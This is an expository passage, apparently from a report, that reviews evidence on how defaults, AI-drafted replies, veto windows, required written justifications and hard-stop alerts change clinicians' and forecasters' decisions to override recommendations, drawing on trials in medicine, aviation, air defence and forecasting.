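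The effect of making generic drugs the default can vary even within one project. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* summarises a 2015 study by Patel and colleagues of 255 physicians at four clinics. Two of the clinics changed their search so that entering a brand name listed only the generic equivalents. Compared with the other two clinics, generic prescribing rose by 10.5 points for beta blockers and 4 points for statins. For proton-pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, the rise was 2.1 points and not statistically significant. A doctor who wanted the brand presumably had to look for it elsewhere, so the default also added friction.

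Hospitals can also remove a default and make the doctor type a number. Bachhuber and colleagues cite two earlier studies of this approach for opioids, which had mixed results. In *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) report that prescribing fell in the four months after one emergency department did this, compared with the four months before. Such before-and-after comparisons call for caution, because in the Bronx trial the share of small prescriptions rose from 28.4% to 36.0% even at the sites where nothing changed.

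### Drafts that are ready to send

A doctor can check the one number in a dose box at a glance. Hospitals now also use language models to draft whole replies to patients' messages, which the doctor can send unchanged or edit first. The draft is a default for the wording but usually not for sending, because the reply goes out only if someone sends it.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch mistakes in such drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages with AI-written replies, and four of the replies contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination and another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. A third treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five of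 the 20 physicians caught the error.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each erroneous draft unedited, so roughly a quarter of the time a physician edited the draft but left the error in. Only one physician corrected all four erroneous drafts, yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy. An organisation that counts edits as proof of careful review would have been wrong about many of these replies. Because every physician worked from drafts, the experiment can't show how many of the same mistakes they would have made writing their own replies.

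Doctors at work seem much less willing to use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) also reports low use in live pilots, where clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. The simulation asked physicians to work through every draft, whereas a doctor in a clinic can ignore a poor one and start again. Doctors could therefore use few drafts and still check those few carelessly, and the New York records don't establish how many errors reached patients.

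Discarding an AI draft and starting again may often be sensible. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports research suggesting that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), estimates how much text a clinician would add or delete rather than timing doctors at work. If the conclusion is right, a draft can slow down a careful doctor even though it saves a careless one nearly all the time needed to write a reply.

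Drafted notes of clinic visits raise the same problem. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), software listened to visits and wrote the notes. Among the 960 notes with editing data, physicians left 14.9% unchanged and altered a median of 9% of the words. The average share of words altered by individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which is hard to explain by draft quality alone. A physician may still have read an unedited note carefully and found it good. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), clinicians reported verifying about 70% of AI-drafted content on average, and those who trusted the tools more checked less.

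### Acting unless somebody objects

With the strongest kind of default, the machine carries out its own recommendation unless somebody stops it. A recommendation that nobody reads can then do harm, unlike a draft left unread in an inbox.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, included this arrangement in a ten-level scale of automation, published in 1978 in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the low end a person does everything, and at the high end the computer decides and acts without having to tell anyone. The important boundary here is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it chooses an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. In a version of the scale that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000, the person at level 6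 has only a *restricted* time to veto. Aviation researchers call the approval arrangement *management by consent* and the veto arrangement *management by exception*.

Suppose the lisinopril tool can run either way, with a veto window of 15 minutes. The doctor is unsure about the dose and wants to check the chart, but a colleague calls her to an emergency.

| Time | The tool needs approval | The tool acts unless vetoed |
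|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The recommendation appears | The recommendation appears and the clock starts |
| 2:03 | The doctor has a doubt and leaves | The doctor has a doubt and leaves |
| 2:15 | Nothing happens | The prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2:40 | She checks the chart and rejects the dose | She checks the chart and has to phone the pharmacy |

The doctor does the same thing in both columns. When the tool needs her approval, delaying is the easiest way to refuse, because she doesn't have to fill in a form, give a reason or make up her mind. The patient gets no tablets until she approves them. With a veto window, delay counts as acceptance. The blood-pressure alert described earlier recorded "will review chart" as an override, but here the prescription goes out if she plans to review the chart and doesn't veto in time.

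The window also changes how much harder it is to refuse than to accept. When the tool needs approval, refusing takes no effort and accepting takes a click, so refusing is slightly easier. When the tool acts by itself, accepting takes no effort, but to refuse, the doctor has to notice the recommendation, make up her mind and click before time runs out. A button that pauses the clock would restore most of what she lost, provided she didn't have to justify pressing it.

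A veto window can do less harm than requiring approval. Suppose the tool makes 100 recommendations in a day, 20 of them wrong, and the doctor has time to consider 70. If the 30 she never reaches have the same mix, 24 are right and six are wrong. Requiring approval blocks all 30, so 24 patients miss a treatment they should have had. A veto window lets all 30 through, including the six mistakes. The window does less harm overall if a wrong prescription is less than four times as bad as a missed one. But it also hides the doctor's shortage of time, because the 30 recommendations are recorded as cases in which nobody objected instead of piling up where a manager can see them.

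Shortening a veto window may strengthen the default even among people who look before it closes. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults favouring an action had more influence when people had little time to decide. With more time, the advantage was trivial or absent. The experiments did not test veto windows.

People who must approve an action can still miss what is wrong with it. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter tested management by consent with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who flew eight simulated descents while air traffic controllers sent them instructions. Each descent contained a conflict, either in the instruction itself or in how the aircraft's automation proposed to carry it out. The pilots often missed these conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation did more than they had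 asked for. The study, published in 2001, shows how consent fails, but it had no veto condition, so it can't show whether a veto would work better or worse. In a separate survey by Olson and Sarter, airline pilots generally preferred management by consent but became more open to management by exception when they were busy and the task was less critical.

Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper compared the two arrangements directly in 2002. Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones by hand, with software that waited for their consent, or with software that acted unless they stopped it. The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for the others. On some measures, people performed clearly better with the software that waited for consent than with either alternative. Effects on workload and trust depended on the number of drones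 and the accuracy of the advice. With only 12 participants, the result is suggestive at best, and consent could lose its advantage when an operator has too many drones to approve each action.

The case for letting the machine act is strongest in air defence, because a crew that waits may be killed before it decides. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

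That crew launched the missile themselves, so they nominally gave consent. A second shooting, on 2 April, was closer to a failed veto. Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None*, describes how the crew brought their launchers to readiness while the system was in automatic mode. They meant to prepare to fire, but the system needed no further command in that mode, so they had in effect given up their veto without realising it.

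In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The procedure suited a heavy missile attack, when hesitating over a real missile could be fatal. But in 2003 the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft and the enemy fired few missiles. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

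## Requiring written reasons for going against the recommendation

A justification requirement makes users write down why they are overriding a recommendation, so it is much harder to miss than a pre-filled box, which can change a decision without the user noticing. The best-known test of such a requirement concerned antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu. Viruses cause most of these illnesses and antibiotics don't work on viruses, yet American doctors kept prescribing them, and efforts to educate doctors had reduced prescribing only modestly.

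### The antibiotic trial

Daniella Meeker and colleagues ran the 18-month trial with 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, and published it in 2016 as *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. They tested three measures, each either on or off, and randomly assigned each practice one of the eight possible combinations (a 2×2×2 design). All the clinicians, including those at practices assigned none of the measures, first took a short online course on the guidelines.

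*Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), the protocol for the trial, describes one of the measures, an accountable justification. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic and entered a diagnosis such as a cold, an alert appeared with a brief summary of the guideline. A clinician who still wanted the antibiotic was to tick a box and type a reason, with no stock reasons to choose from. The alert warned that the reason would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician typed nothing, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." Cancelling the order avoided both the typing and the note. The alert did not appear for patients with certain other conditions, because the guideline might not apply to them.

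Another measure, "suggested alternatives", showed clinicians a list of other treatments and printable patient leaflets when they entered the diagnosis. The last, "peer comparison", was a regular email telling clinicians whether they were among the 10% who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. Emails to the rest had the subject line "You are not a top performer. You are prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics."

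| Measure | Visits with an unnecessary antibiotic, at the start | After 18 months | Fall beyond that of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Most of the fall in unnecessary prescribing from 23.2% to 5.2% would probably have happened without the prompt, since prescribing also fell by 11 points in the control practices. Their clinicians had taken the course too, and knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions. The prompt accounted for the remaining 7.0 points. If the practices with the prompt had improved only as much as the controls, they would have ended at about 12%, so the prompt prevented more than half of the unnecessary prescriptions that would have remained.

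### Effort or exposure

The list of alternatives also interrupted clinicians but didn't require a reason, and its effect was not statistically significant. The justification prompt still may not have been any better than the list, because their 95% confidence intervals mostly overlap. The interval for the list runs from a reduction of 7.8 points to an increase of 0.1, and the interval for the prompt runs from a reduction of 9.1 points to a reduction of 2.9. These results therefore don't show that the prompt worked only because it required a written reason.

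The list also differed from the prompt in more than one way. It appeared whether or not the clinician was going to order an antibiotic, so it added about as much friction to one choice as to the other. The prompt added friction only to the override, which took extra time and exposed the clinician to scrutiny. Because the list added neither burden specifically to prescribing, comparing it with the prompt can't show whether the time or the scrutiny mattered.

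The emails are better evidence that effort isn't essential. They added no time to any prescription but still lowered prescribing by 5.2 points more than in the control practices. Colleagues didn't see the emails, so the clinician faced an unflattering comparison more than exposure in the strict sense.

The option to leave the field blank supports the same conclusion, because it took almost no time and the only remaining deterrent was an awkward note in the patient's record that no reason was given. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* covers three later pilots in Chicago that used the same prompt for opioids, risky drugs in older patients and unneeded tests. Clinicians typed a reason in 64.2% of encounters and left the field blank in the rest. The average reason was 29 characters long, about the length of one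 clinician's "has tried 4 other therapies", and few clinicians would abandon a prescription they believed in just to avoid typing that much.

Persell and colleagues designed the prompt to work in several ways at once. It told clinicians what the profession expected of them, let colleagues judge the decision, and made not prescribing the easier course. The researchers also thought that people regret a bad outcome more when they actively chose the option that led to it. Even if such a prompt works, its success doesn't show which part was responsible. To find out, a trial would have to give some clinicians a reason box that colleagues can read and others an identical box that nobody reads. None of the trials described here did so.

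In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of psychological research, mostly from laboratories, and found that having to justify a decision often fails to make people think harder. People become more careful and self-critical when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. It also helps if the audience has a legitimate reason to ask and cares about accuracy and how people reached their decision.

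People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it, which takes less thought. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments that they were right, which psychologists call *defensive bolstering*. In a single experiment published in 1989, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger produced all of these reactions by varying what students knew about their audience and when they learned they would have to defend their views on controversial issues.

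The antibiotic prompt met few of the conditions for careful thought. It stated the guideline, so clinicians knew which answer the people reading their reasons would prefer, and it appeared after they had entered the order. On Lerner and Tetlock's account, a clinician seeing the prompt for the first time should mostly defend the prescription. After many prompts, she knows it is coming and may decide to follow the guideline before she opens the order screen.

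Conforming to a guideline improves decisions if the guideline is right for the patient. But a clinician who prescribes fewer antibiotics because colleagues might disapprove will also be less likely to prescribe them to the occasional patient whose apparent bronchitis is early pneumonia. A prompt that made her think harder should help her distinguish such patients from those who only have bronchitis.

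### When the prompt is missing

In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016) piloted the same three measures in a randomised trial of 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic and found no effect from the prompt. Over a year, unnecessary prescribing fell from 22.2% to 4.7% of visits among clinicians who had the prompt and from 29.4% to 5.9% among those who didn't. After adjustment for each clinician's earlier prescribing, the odds ratio was 0.98, where 1 means no effect. The confidence interval was 0.42 to 2.29, so the pilot could have missed a large effect in either direction.

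Prescribing fell across the trial, even among the four clinicians who received none of the measures, whose rate dropped from 12.3% to 3.4%. Among ten physicians at the clinic who were not in the trial, it fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%. Persell and colleagues suspect that participants prescribed less because they knew they were being watched, and that prescribing then became so rare that no prompt could reduce it much further. Participants had also taken the course and received up to $300 a month, and people who volunteer for such a trial may be more willing to change. If observation was the main cause, a form may add little where clinicians already feel observed.

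The larger trial's prompt lost most of its effect within a year after the researchers switched it off. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues (2017) followed the practices for another 12 months. Unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% where clinicians had been required to give reasons, while it continued to fall in the control practices, from 14.2% to 11.8%. Prescribing also rose after the emails stopped, but only from 4.8% to 6.3%, and it stayed below the control practices' rate.

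Once the prompt was removed, most clinicians who had spent a year and a half writing reasons apparently had the same habits as colleagues who had never written any. This is what one would expect if the prompt worked as friction, which has an effect only while it is present. If it had persuaded clinicians that these prescriptions were wrong, more of the effect should have lasted. An organisation would therefore need to keep a justification requirement running, despite any irritation it causes, and can't treat it as training that staff will one day complete.

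### Which prescriptions disappeared

The main result of the antibiotic trial can't show whether the prompt prevented good overrides along with bad ones. It covers only visits for illnesses that antibiotics don't help and excludes patients with complicating conditions, so nearly every override it counts is bad by definition. This was sensible for a trial about overprescribing, but a clinician who correctly spotted an exception would be counted as a failure.

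Clinicians could also have avoided the prompt by changing the diagnosis. A doctor who wants to prescribe an antibiotic can record a sinus infection, for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate, and the prescription is then left out of the count of inappropriate prescriptions. Persell and colleagues looked for this in the Chicago pilot and found no sign of it. Diagnoses that never justify an antibiotic rose from 26.0% of respiratory visits in the year before the pilot to 28.7% during it, whereas switching diagnoses would have lowered the share. However, the figures combine clinicians who had the prompt with those who didn't, and could mask switching by a few individuals.

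Missed infections are the most direct evidence about good overrides. Meeker and colleagues counted patients who had gone home without an antibiotic and came back within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection. This happened after 0.4% of such visits in the control practices and 1.4% in practices that had both the justification prompt and the emails. No other combination differed significantly from the controls, so the prompt alone was not clearly responsible. With so many combinations, one could also stand out by chance. But the result fits what one would expect if two kinds of social pressure together made some clinicians too reluctant to prescribe.

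A return visit doesn't prove that the clinician was wrong to withhold the antibiotic. In the pilot, a physician read the records of 18 patients who came back, without knowing which measures each clinician had received. Seven of the patients had received an antibiotic within a day of the original visit, without having to ask again, and three would probably not have benefited from one. An earlier antibiotic might have helped the other eight, who were spread evenly across the groups. None of them died or had a long hospital stay.

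If one more patient in a hundred returns with an infection while seven fewer get a useless drug, the trade may well be worthwhile, because antibiotics have side effects and their overuse breeds resistant bacteria. The calculation would be different for a tool whose recommendations are wrong more often than those of a guideline about the common cold.

### Later trials in medicine

The largest success since then concerned excessive testing and treatment of older people. Stephen Persell and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, randomised 60 clinics with 371 primary care clinicians. All the clinicians received brief training, and half of the clinics also got alerts that described the possible harms, appealed to professional norms and held clinicians accountable for going ahead. After 18 months, relative to the change in the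 other clinics, prostate cancer blood tests in the clinics with alerts fell by 8.7 a year per 100 men aged 76 or over, from about 25. Urine tests for vague symptoms in women aged 65 or over fell by 5.5 per 100, from about 24, and overtreatment of diabetes in people aged 75 or over fell by 1.4 per 100, from about 17.

The pilot for this trial suggests that the alerts could have an effect even when clinicians gave no reason. The pilot alerts required a reason for the prostate and urine tests, but clinicians typed one in response to only 21% of them. Some presumably cancelled the test, and others left the reason blank. The alerts in the full trial also described the harms of testing, so the trial can't show how much requiring a reason added to the effect of the warning.

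The trial also checked for harm to patients. Emergency visits related to urinary infections or high blood sugar did not increase, but among patients whose diabetes had been overtreated, poor blood sugar control became slightly more common, by about one patient in 200. Some of their doctors may have cut back treatment that the patient needed. This risk is greater for diabetes treatment, which has to be adjusted to the patient, than for prostate cancer testing in 80-year-olds without symptoms, which there are few good reasons to do.

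The PONDER-ICU trial, by Katherine Courtright and colleagues, tested two prompts for doctors in 17 intensive care units at ten American hospitals. It included more than 3,000 patients who had a serious chronic illness and were on a ventilator. One prompt required doctors to record how well they expected the patient to be functioning in six months. The other required a reason if they had not offered the option of care focused on comfort. Neither prompt reduced the length of the hospital stay, which was the trial's main measure.

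That result is weak evidence about whether the doctors complied. A doctor who dislikes writing the reason can avoid it by having the conversation, and the family may then choose to continue treatment. In that case, the prompt would have changed what the doctor did without changing the length of stay. In the antibiotic trial, the outcome measured was the clinician's own decision. Trials that measure something several steps removed from the prompt will tend to find smaller effects, and their failures are harder to interpret.

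*When Nudges Don't Budge* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2025) examined alerts at NYU Langone, a New York health system, that encouraged doctors to reduce diabetes medication in older patients. A randomised trial had found that the alerts and related tools made no significant difference. Doctors could explain their response in an optional comment box, but they left only 779 comments on 67,412 alerts, a little over 1%.

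In the Chicago pilots, clinicians gave reasons in 64% of encounters with prompts that put a note in the record if they wrote nothing. The subjects and hospitals differed from those in the New York study, but the gap in response rates is so wide that the automatic note probably explains much of it. The New York study never required reasons, so it is not evidence against requiring them. It does show some obstacles that a requirement wouldn't remove. The most common complaint was that the guideline was wrong for the patient. In 125 comments, doctors said that somebody else was managing the patient's diabetes. If the hospital had made the box compulsory, these doctors would have had to explain at every visit why they were not changing a colleague's prescription.

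Stopping an established practice may also be harder than prompting a neglected one. Nguyen, Kunta and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, reviewed 54 randomised trials of alerts, defaults and similar devices in primary care. They report improvement in 54.7% of the trials that tried to increase a behaviour, but in only 9.1% (one of 11) of those that tried to reduce one. The small number of trials makes the second figure uncertain, and most of the 54 tested the device together with something else, such as training. Still, nearly all the justification requirements in this section aim to reduce something, so anyone planning a new one should probably expect a smaller effect than the antibiotic trial's.

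### Attaching the reason to a machine's prediction

The prompts described so far enforced written guidelines. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a machine-learning model determines which patients' doctors must give reasons. Every week, the model uses health records to estimate each patient's risk of an opioid overdose in the next three months. It flags patients whose scores would fall in roughly the top 7.5% of its training data.

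The researchers randomised the 181 primary care practices of UPMC, a Pennsylvania health system, to three groups. One group continues as usual, another sees a passive alert in the record of each flagged patient, and the third sees the same alert plus interruptions. If a flagged patient has no naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, a prompt appears with an order for it already selected. A request for a written reason appears if the doctor starts opioids in a flagged patient who has had none for a year, prescribes more than the equivalent of 50 milligrams of morphine a day, or combines opioids with benzodiazepines, sedatives that make an overdose more likely.

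A doctor can dismiss the request without writing anything, or defer it until later in the visit. A dismissed request returns at the next visit where the same problem arises, but writing a reason stops it for three months. This reverses the usual incentive, because a little typing now prevents interruptions later. The benefit depends on how often she sees the patient. One sentence could prevent half a dozen alerts for someone who comes in every fortnight, but none for someone who comes twice a year.

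The main outcome in Gellad and colleagues' trial is a score from 0 to 3. Patients get one point each for having naloxone, not being on a high dose, and not taking opioids and benzodiazepines together. To calculate how many patients they needed, the researchers assumed that the full set of prompts would raise the share of patients with naloxone from 12% to 20.7%, the share not on a high dose from 90% to 92.7%, and the share not taking the two drugs together from 94% to 95.3%. On these assumptions, about two thirds of the improvement would come from naloxone, and the naloxone prompt doesn't require a written justification. The trial could therefore succeed even if requiring reasons had no effect. The separate results for doses and drug combinations will be better evidence of that effect.

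The score also treats every reduction in opioids as an improvement. A patient who stops getting opioids earns both opioid-related points, whether the doctor ended a dangerous prescription or left the patient in severe pain. The researchers will count emergency visits and hospital stays, but the main analysis covers only about 800 patients over four months, and they acknowledge that it is too small to detect a difference in overdoses. It will provide even less evidence about patients whom the model wrongly flagged and whose doctors had to justify an ordinary prescription. The team expects results by mid-2027.

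### Forecasters and their adjustments

Researchers can tell good overrides from bad ones more easily in forecasting, because they can invent the data and so know what the right forecast would have been. Many companies use software to predict next month's sales and let managers adjust the prediction, which they often do. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong et al., 2015) cites a study of managers who changed 99.7% of 8,411 sales forecasts for medicines. After feedback on the harm their changes did, they still changed 98.4%.

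Some adjustments are well founded. If a supermarket is about to run a promotion that isn't in the software's data, the manager should raise the forecast. But people also see patterns in random ups and downs, and change forecasts that were fine. A designer would like to prevent these needless changes without discouraging the well-founded ones.

Paul Goodwin's *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) describes an experiment that tested ways to get people to make better use of software's forecasts. One method made the software's forecast the default, so people had to ask explicitly to change it. Another required them to record a reason for the change. Both led people to make better use of the forecasts and improved accuracy. A third method, in which people entered the size of their adjustment instead of a new forecast, was less successful.

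Requiring a reason had a large effect. Armstrong et al. report that, of the 48 participants in the experiment, those without special instructions changed 85% of the forecasts, while those who had to pick a reason from a list changed 35%. The median error was 10% in the first group and 3.6% in the second. Armstrong et al. also say that both sets of forecasts were 2.8% less accurate than the software's own, which can't be true of both if their errors were so different. They may have meant that the software's unchanged forecasts had an error of 2.8%, in which case people who gave reasons still did slightly worse than if they had changed nothing.

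Most importantly, the requirement made unnecessary adjustments significantly less frequent in the earlier experiment without making people less likely to make beneficial ones, as Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) report in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*. No medical trial described here has shown this so directly.

One explanation is that a required reason is harder for some people to give than for others. Someone who knows about a promotion can easily find it on the list, but someone who just feels that the line should go up must pick a false reason or give up the change. An extra click is the same for both, and in the threshold formula it deters the refusals the user is least sure about. A required reason can also deter people who feel sure but can't say why, like the nurse whose patient just looks ill. Deterring them is useful only if they are seeing patterns in noise.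 The requirement's selectivity also depends on people picking reasons honestly, which they may do more readily in an hour-long experiment than over years in a job.

The participants in Goodwin's study had no colleagues who would see their reasons in a patient's record, so the result also suggests that a justification requirement can work with little exposure. The emails in the antibiotic trial involved no extra effort, so a single explanation for both results looks unlikely. Having to stop may be enough in some cases, since Goodwin and colleagues report that even having to answer the question "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" made people less likely to make one.

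But making people pause before they change a recommendation doesn't always help. In the 2011 experiment, 130 business students forecast a product's sales for 41 months, nine of which had promotions. If students in one group tried to change the forecast in a month without a promotion, a message warned that this would probably make it worse, and they had to press a button to go ahead. They went ahead more than 77% of the time. The message didn't require a reason, and overall these students predicted underlying demand no more accurately than those who had no warnings.

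For another group, the software blocked any adjustment below a certain size, on the assumption that small changes are mostly tinkering. These students made fewer unnecessary changes, but they were also less likely to attempt an adjustment when there was a promotion (65% of the time, compared with 76% for students with no restrictions). When the software blocked a small change, many entered a bigger one. In months when the only news was office rumour, they did this two thirds of the time, and nearly four fifths of the bigger changes failed to improve the forecast. The restricted group's average error was 27.1%, compared with 23.4% for the unrestricted students. Summarising this research in *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, Goodwin writes that documenting reasons reduced needless adjustments and that both the advice and the ban were ineffective.

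## Blocked actions and approval by a second person

When Goodwin's software blocked a small adjustment, students could get around the block on their own by entering a larger one. Hospitals that block an action often let staff proceed if someone else gives permission.

A reason box accepts whatever the user types, but a pharmacist or supervisor can be busy, ask an awkward question or refuse. The designer therefore no longer controls how much harder it is to override the system than to follow it. A doctor seeking approval for a blocked order might reach the pharmacy in a minute at 2 p.m. but wait twenty minutes at 2 a.m. The difficulty also depends on rank. A senior surgeon who calls a junior pharmacist probably expects a yes, but a newly qualified nurse who has to tell that surgeon the computer is wrong risks looking foolish or insubordinate.

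When an override needs a second person's approval, both people must be sure enough that it is right, and the second usually knows less about the case. Suppose a nurse has examined a patient and is 80% sure that an alert is wrong, while the doctor she rings has only her description and is 60% sure. If wrongly overriding the alert and wrongly following it are equally bad, 60% is enough to justify an override. But the doctor may expect extra blame for a mistake made against the software's recommendation, like the judges in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, who had to be two-thirds sure before going against it. With that threshold, the doctor refuses the override, even though both of them think the alert is probably wrong.

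### Two trials with warfarin

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) tested a new alert meant to stop doctors from prescribing the two together. The study randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident doctors, at two Philadelphia hospitals to the alert or to usual practice.

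When a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once, the alert appeared and blocked the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past it by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems, or by leaving the ordering system and phoning a pharmacist. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, called this a "nearly hard stop" and described the way past it as deliberately inconvenient.

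In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber whenever someone ordered both drugs. With the block, the prescriber had to contact the pharmacist instead. If nobody made contact, a control patient presumably got both drugs, while a patient whose doctor faced the block went without one of them.

The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%). The difference of about 44 percentage points is much larger than the seven-point effect of the written-reason prompt in the antibiotic trial, although the two trials measured different things.

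The researchers stopped the trial in February 2007, about a month early, because four patients had waited for drugs they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days, and that Brian Strom, who led the study, thought the prescribers had probably become distracted and never phoned the pharmacist. A forgotten phone call and a change of mind count the same on the ten-minute measure, so some of the delays may have counted as successes.

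If the clinicians facing the block had behaved like the controls, they would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders. The block therefore stopped roughly 85 more, with one known delay for every 21 of these. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how many of those patients would have bled and how sick the delayed patients were. In an editorial published with the study, David Bates, a Boston physician, argued that the patients who missed the antibiotic faced a greater risk from going without it than from the combination, because the antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections.

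Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed anyone. Penn Medicine denied it in a press release, but Strom told the *Wall Street Journal*'s health blog that the alert "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* The trial's registry entry, *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, gives "four adverse events" as the reason for stopping. In the abstract of their paper, Strom and his co-authors describe the delays as clinically important but mention no injury. The safest reading is that the alert delayed necessary treatment for four people, with no documented lasting damage.

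The hospital's ethics board first objected to the trial because it was so sure the alert would work that it thought withholding it from the control group was unethical. It let the trial go ahead on condition that somebody monitored patients for harm. This monitoring revealed the delays, which the hospital might never have discovered if the board had not objected.

Afterwards the hospitals kept the pharmacists' phone calls, and about 300 patients a year still received both drugs. Some needed both, including some people with HIV. Strom recommended reserving hard stops for cases where blocking the order is the only acceptable option, such as a pregnant woman prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects.

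The same group was also testing a milder alert, which Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) describe in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. The alert warned against combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can also cause bleeding. Some of the 1,963 clinicians had to respond to the alert, while the others got a passive one. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, the response was meant to include a specific reason for the override.

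The milder alert, which required an answer, made no detectable difference. Clinicians gave up the order after 25% of these alerts and 28% of the passive ones. The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22 (confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The trial could have missed a modest benefit, but not one as large as the hard stop's (odds ratio 0.12).

The two trials involved different drugs and different control groups, so the gap between their results doesn't isolate the effect of the block. Strom considered the antibiotic interaction one of the very few that matter, but there is little sign that clinicians took it more seriously. The control group in that trial gave up only 13.5% of their orders, even though a pharmacist phoned them.

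### What reviews of hard stops found

Other hospitals have mostly reported good results. The 2018 review by Powers and colleagues covered 32 articles. TechTarget reports that 11 of the 15 studies of how hospitals delivered care found an improvement, as did half of the studies of patients' health. The improvements included fewer blood clots in injured patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain.

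Only four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops. Three favoured the hard stop, including one in which it saved more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. In the fourth, doctors renewed orders for restraining patients more reliably with either kind of alert, and neither did better. No study compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm. The review therefore supports the claim that blocking an action changes behaviour more than a warning does, but it can't show whether patients are safer as a result.

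Three of the ten studies of users' opinions found poor acceptance and attempts to get around the block. In one, clinicians had to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note. They avoided the template, and documentation didn't improve. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the level that triggered the alert. Doctors often completed a compulsory pain assessment in the quickest way, even when this left contradictory statements in the record.

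Users could lift those blocks by entering information themselves. This avoids the wait for a pharmacist but lets through anyone willing to enter something false. The Philadelphia alert had a small loophole of this kind, because a doctor in a hurry could have falsely claimed to be preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. A block that requires another person's approval is harder to get around, but the patient has to wait for that person.

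Hospitals had fewer problems when they involved users in the design, revised the alerts after complaints or used hard stops rarely. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, similarly recommends including physicians and pharmacists in the decision to introduce a hard stop (*A hard look at hard stops and workarounds*, 2023).

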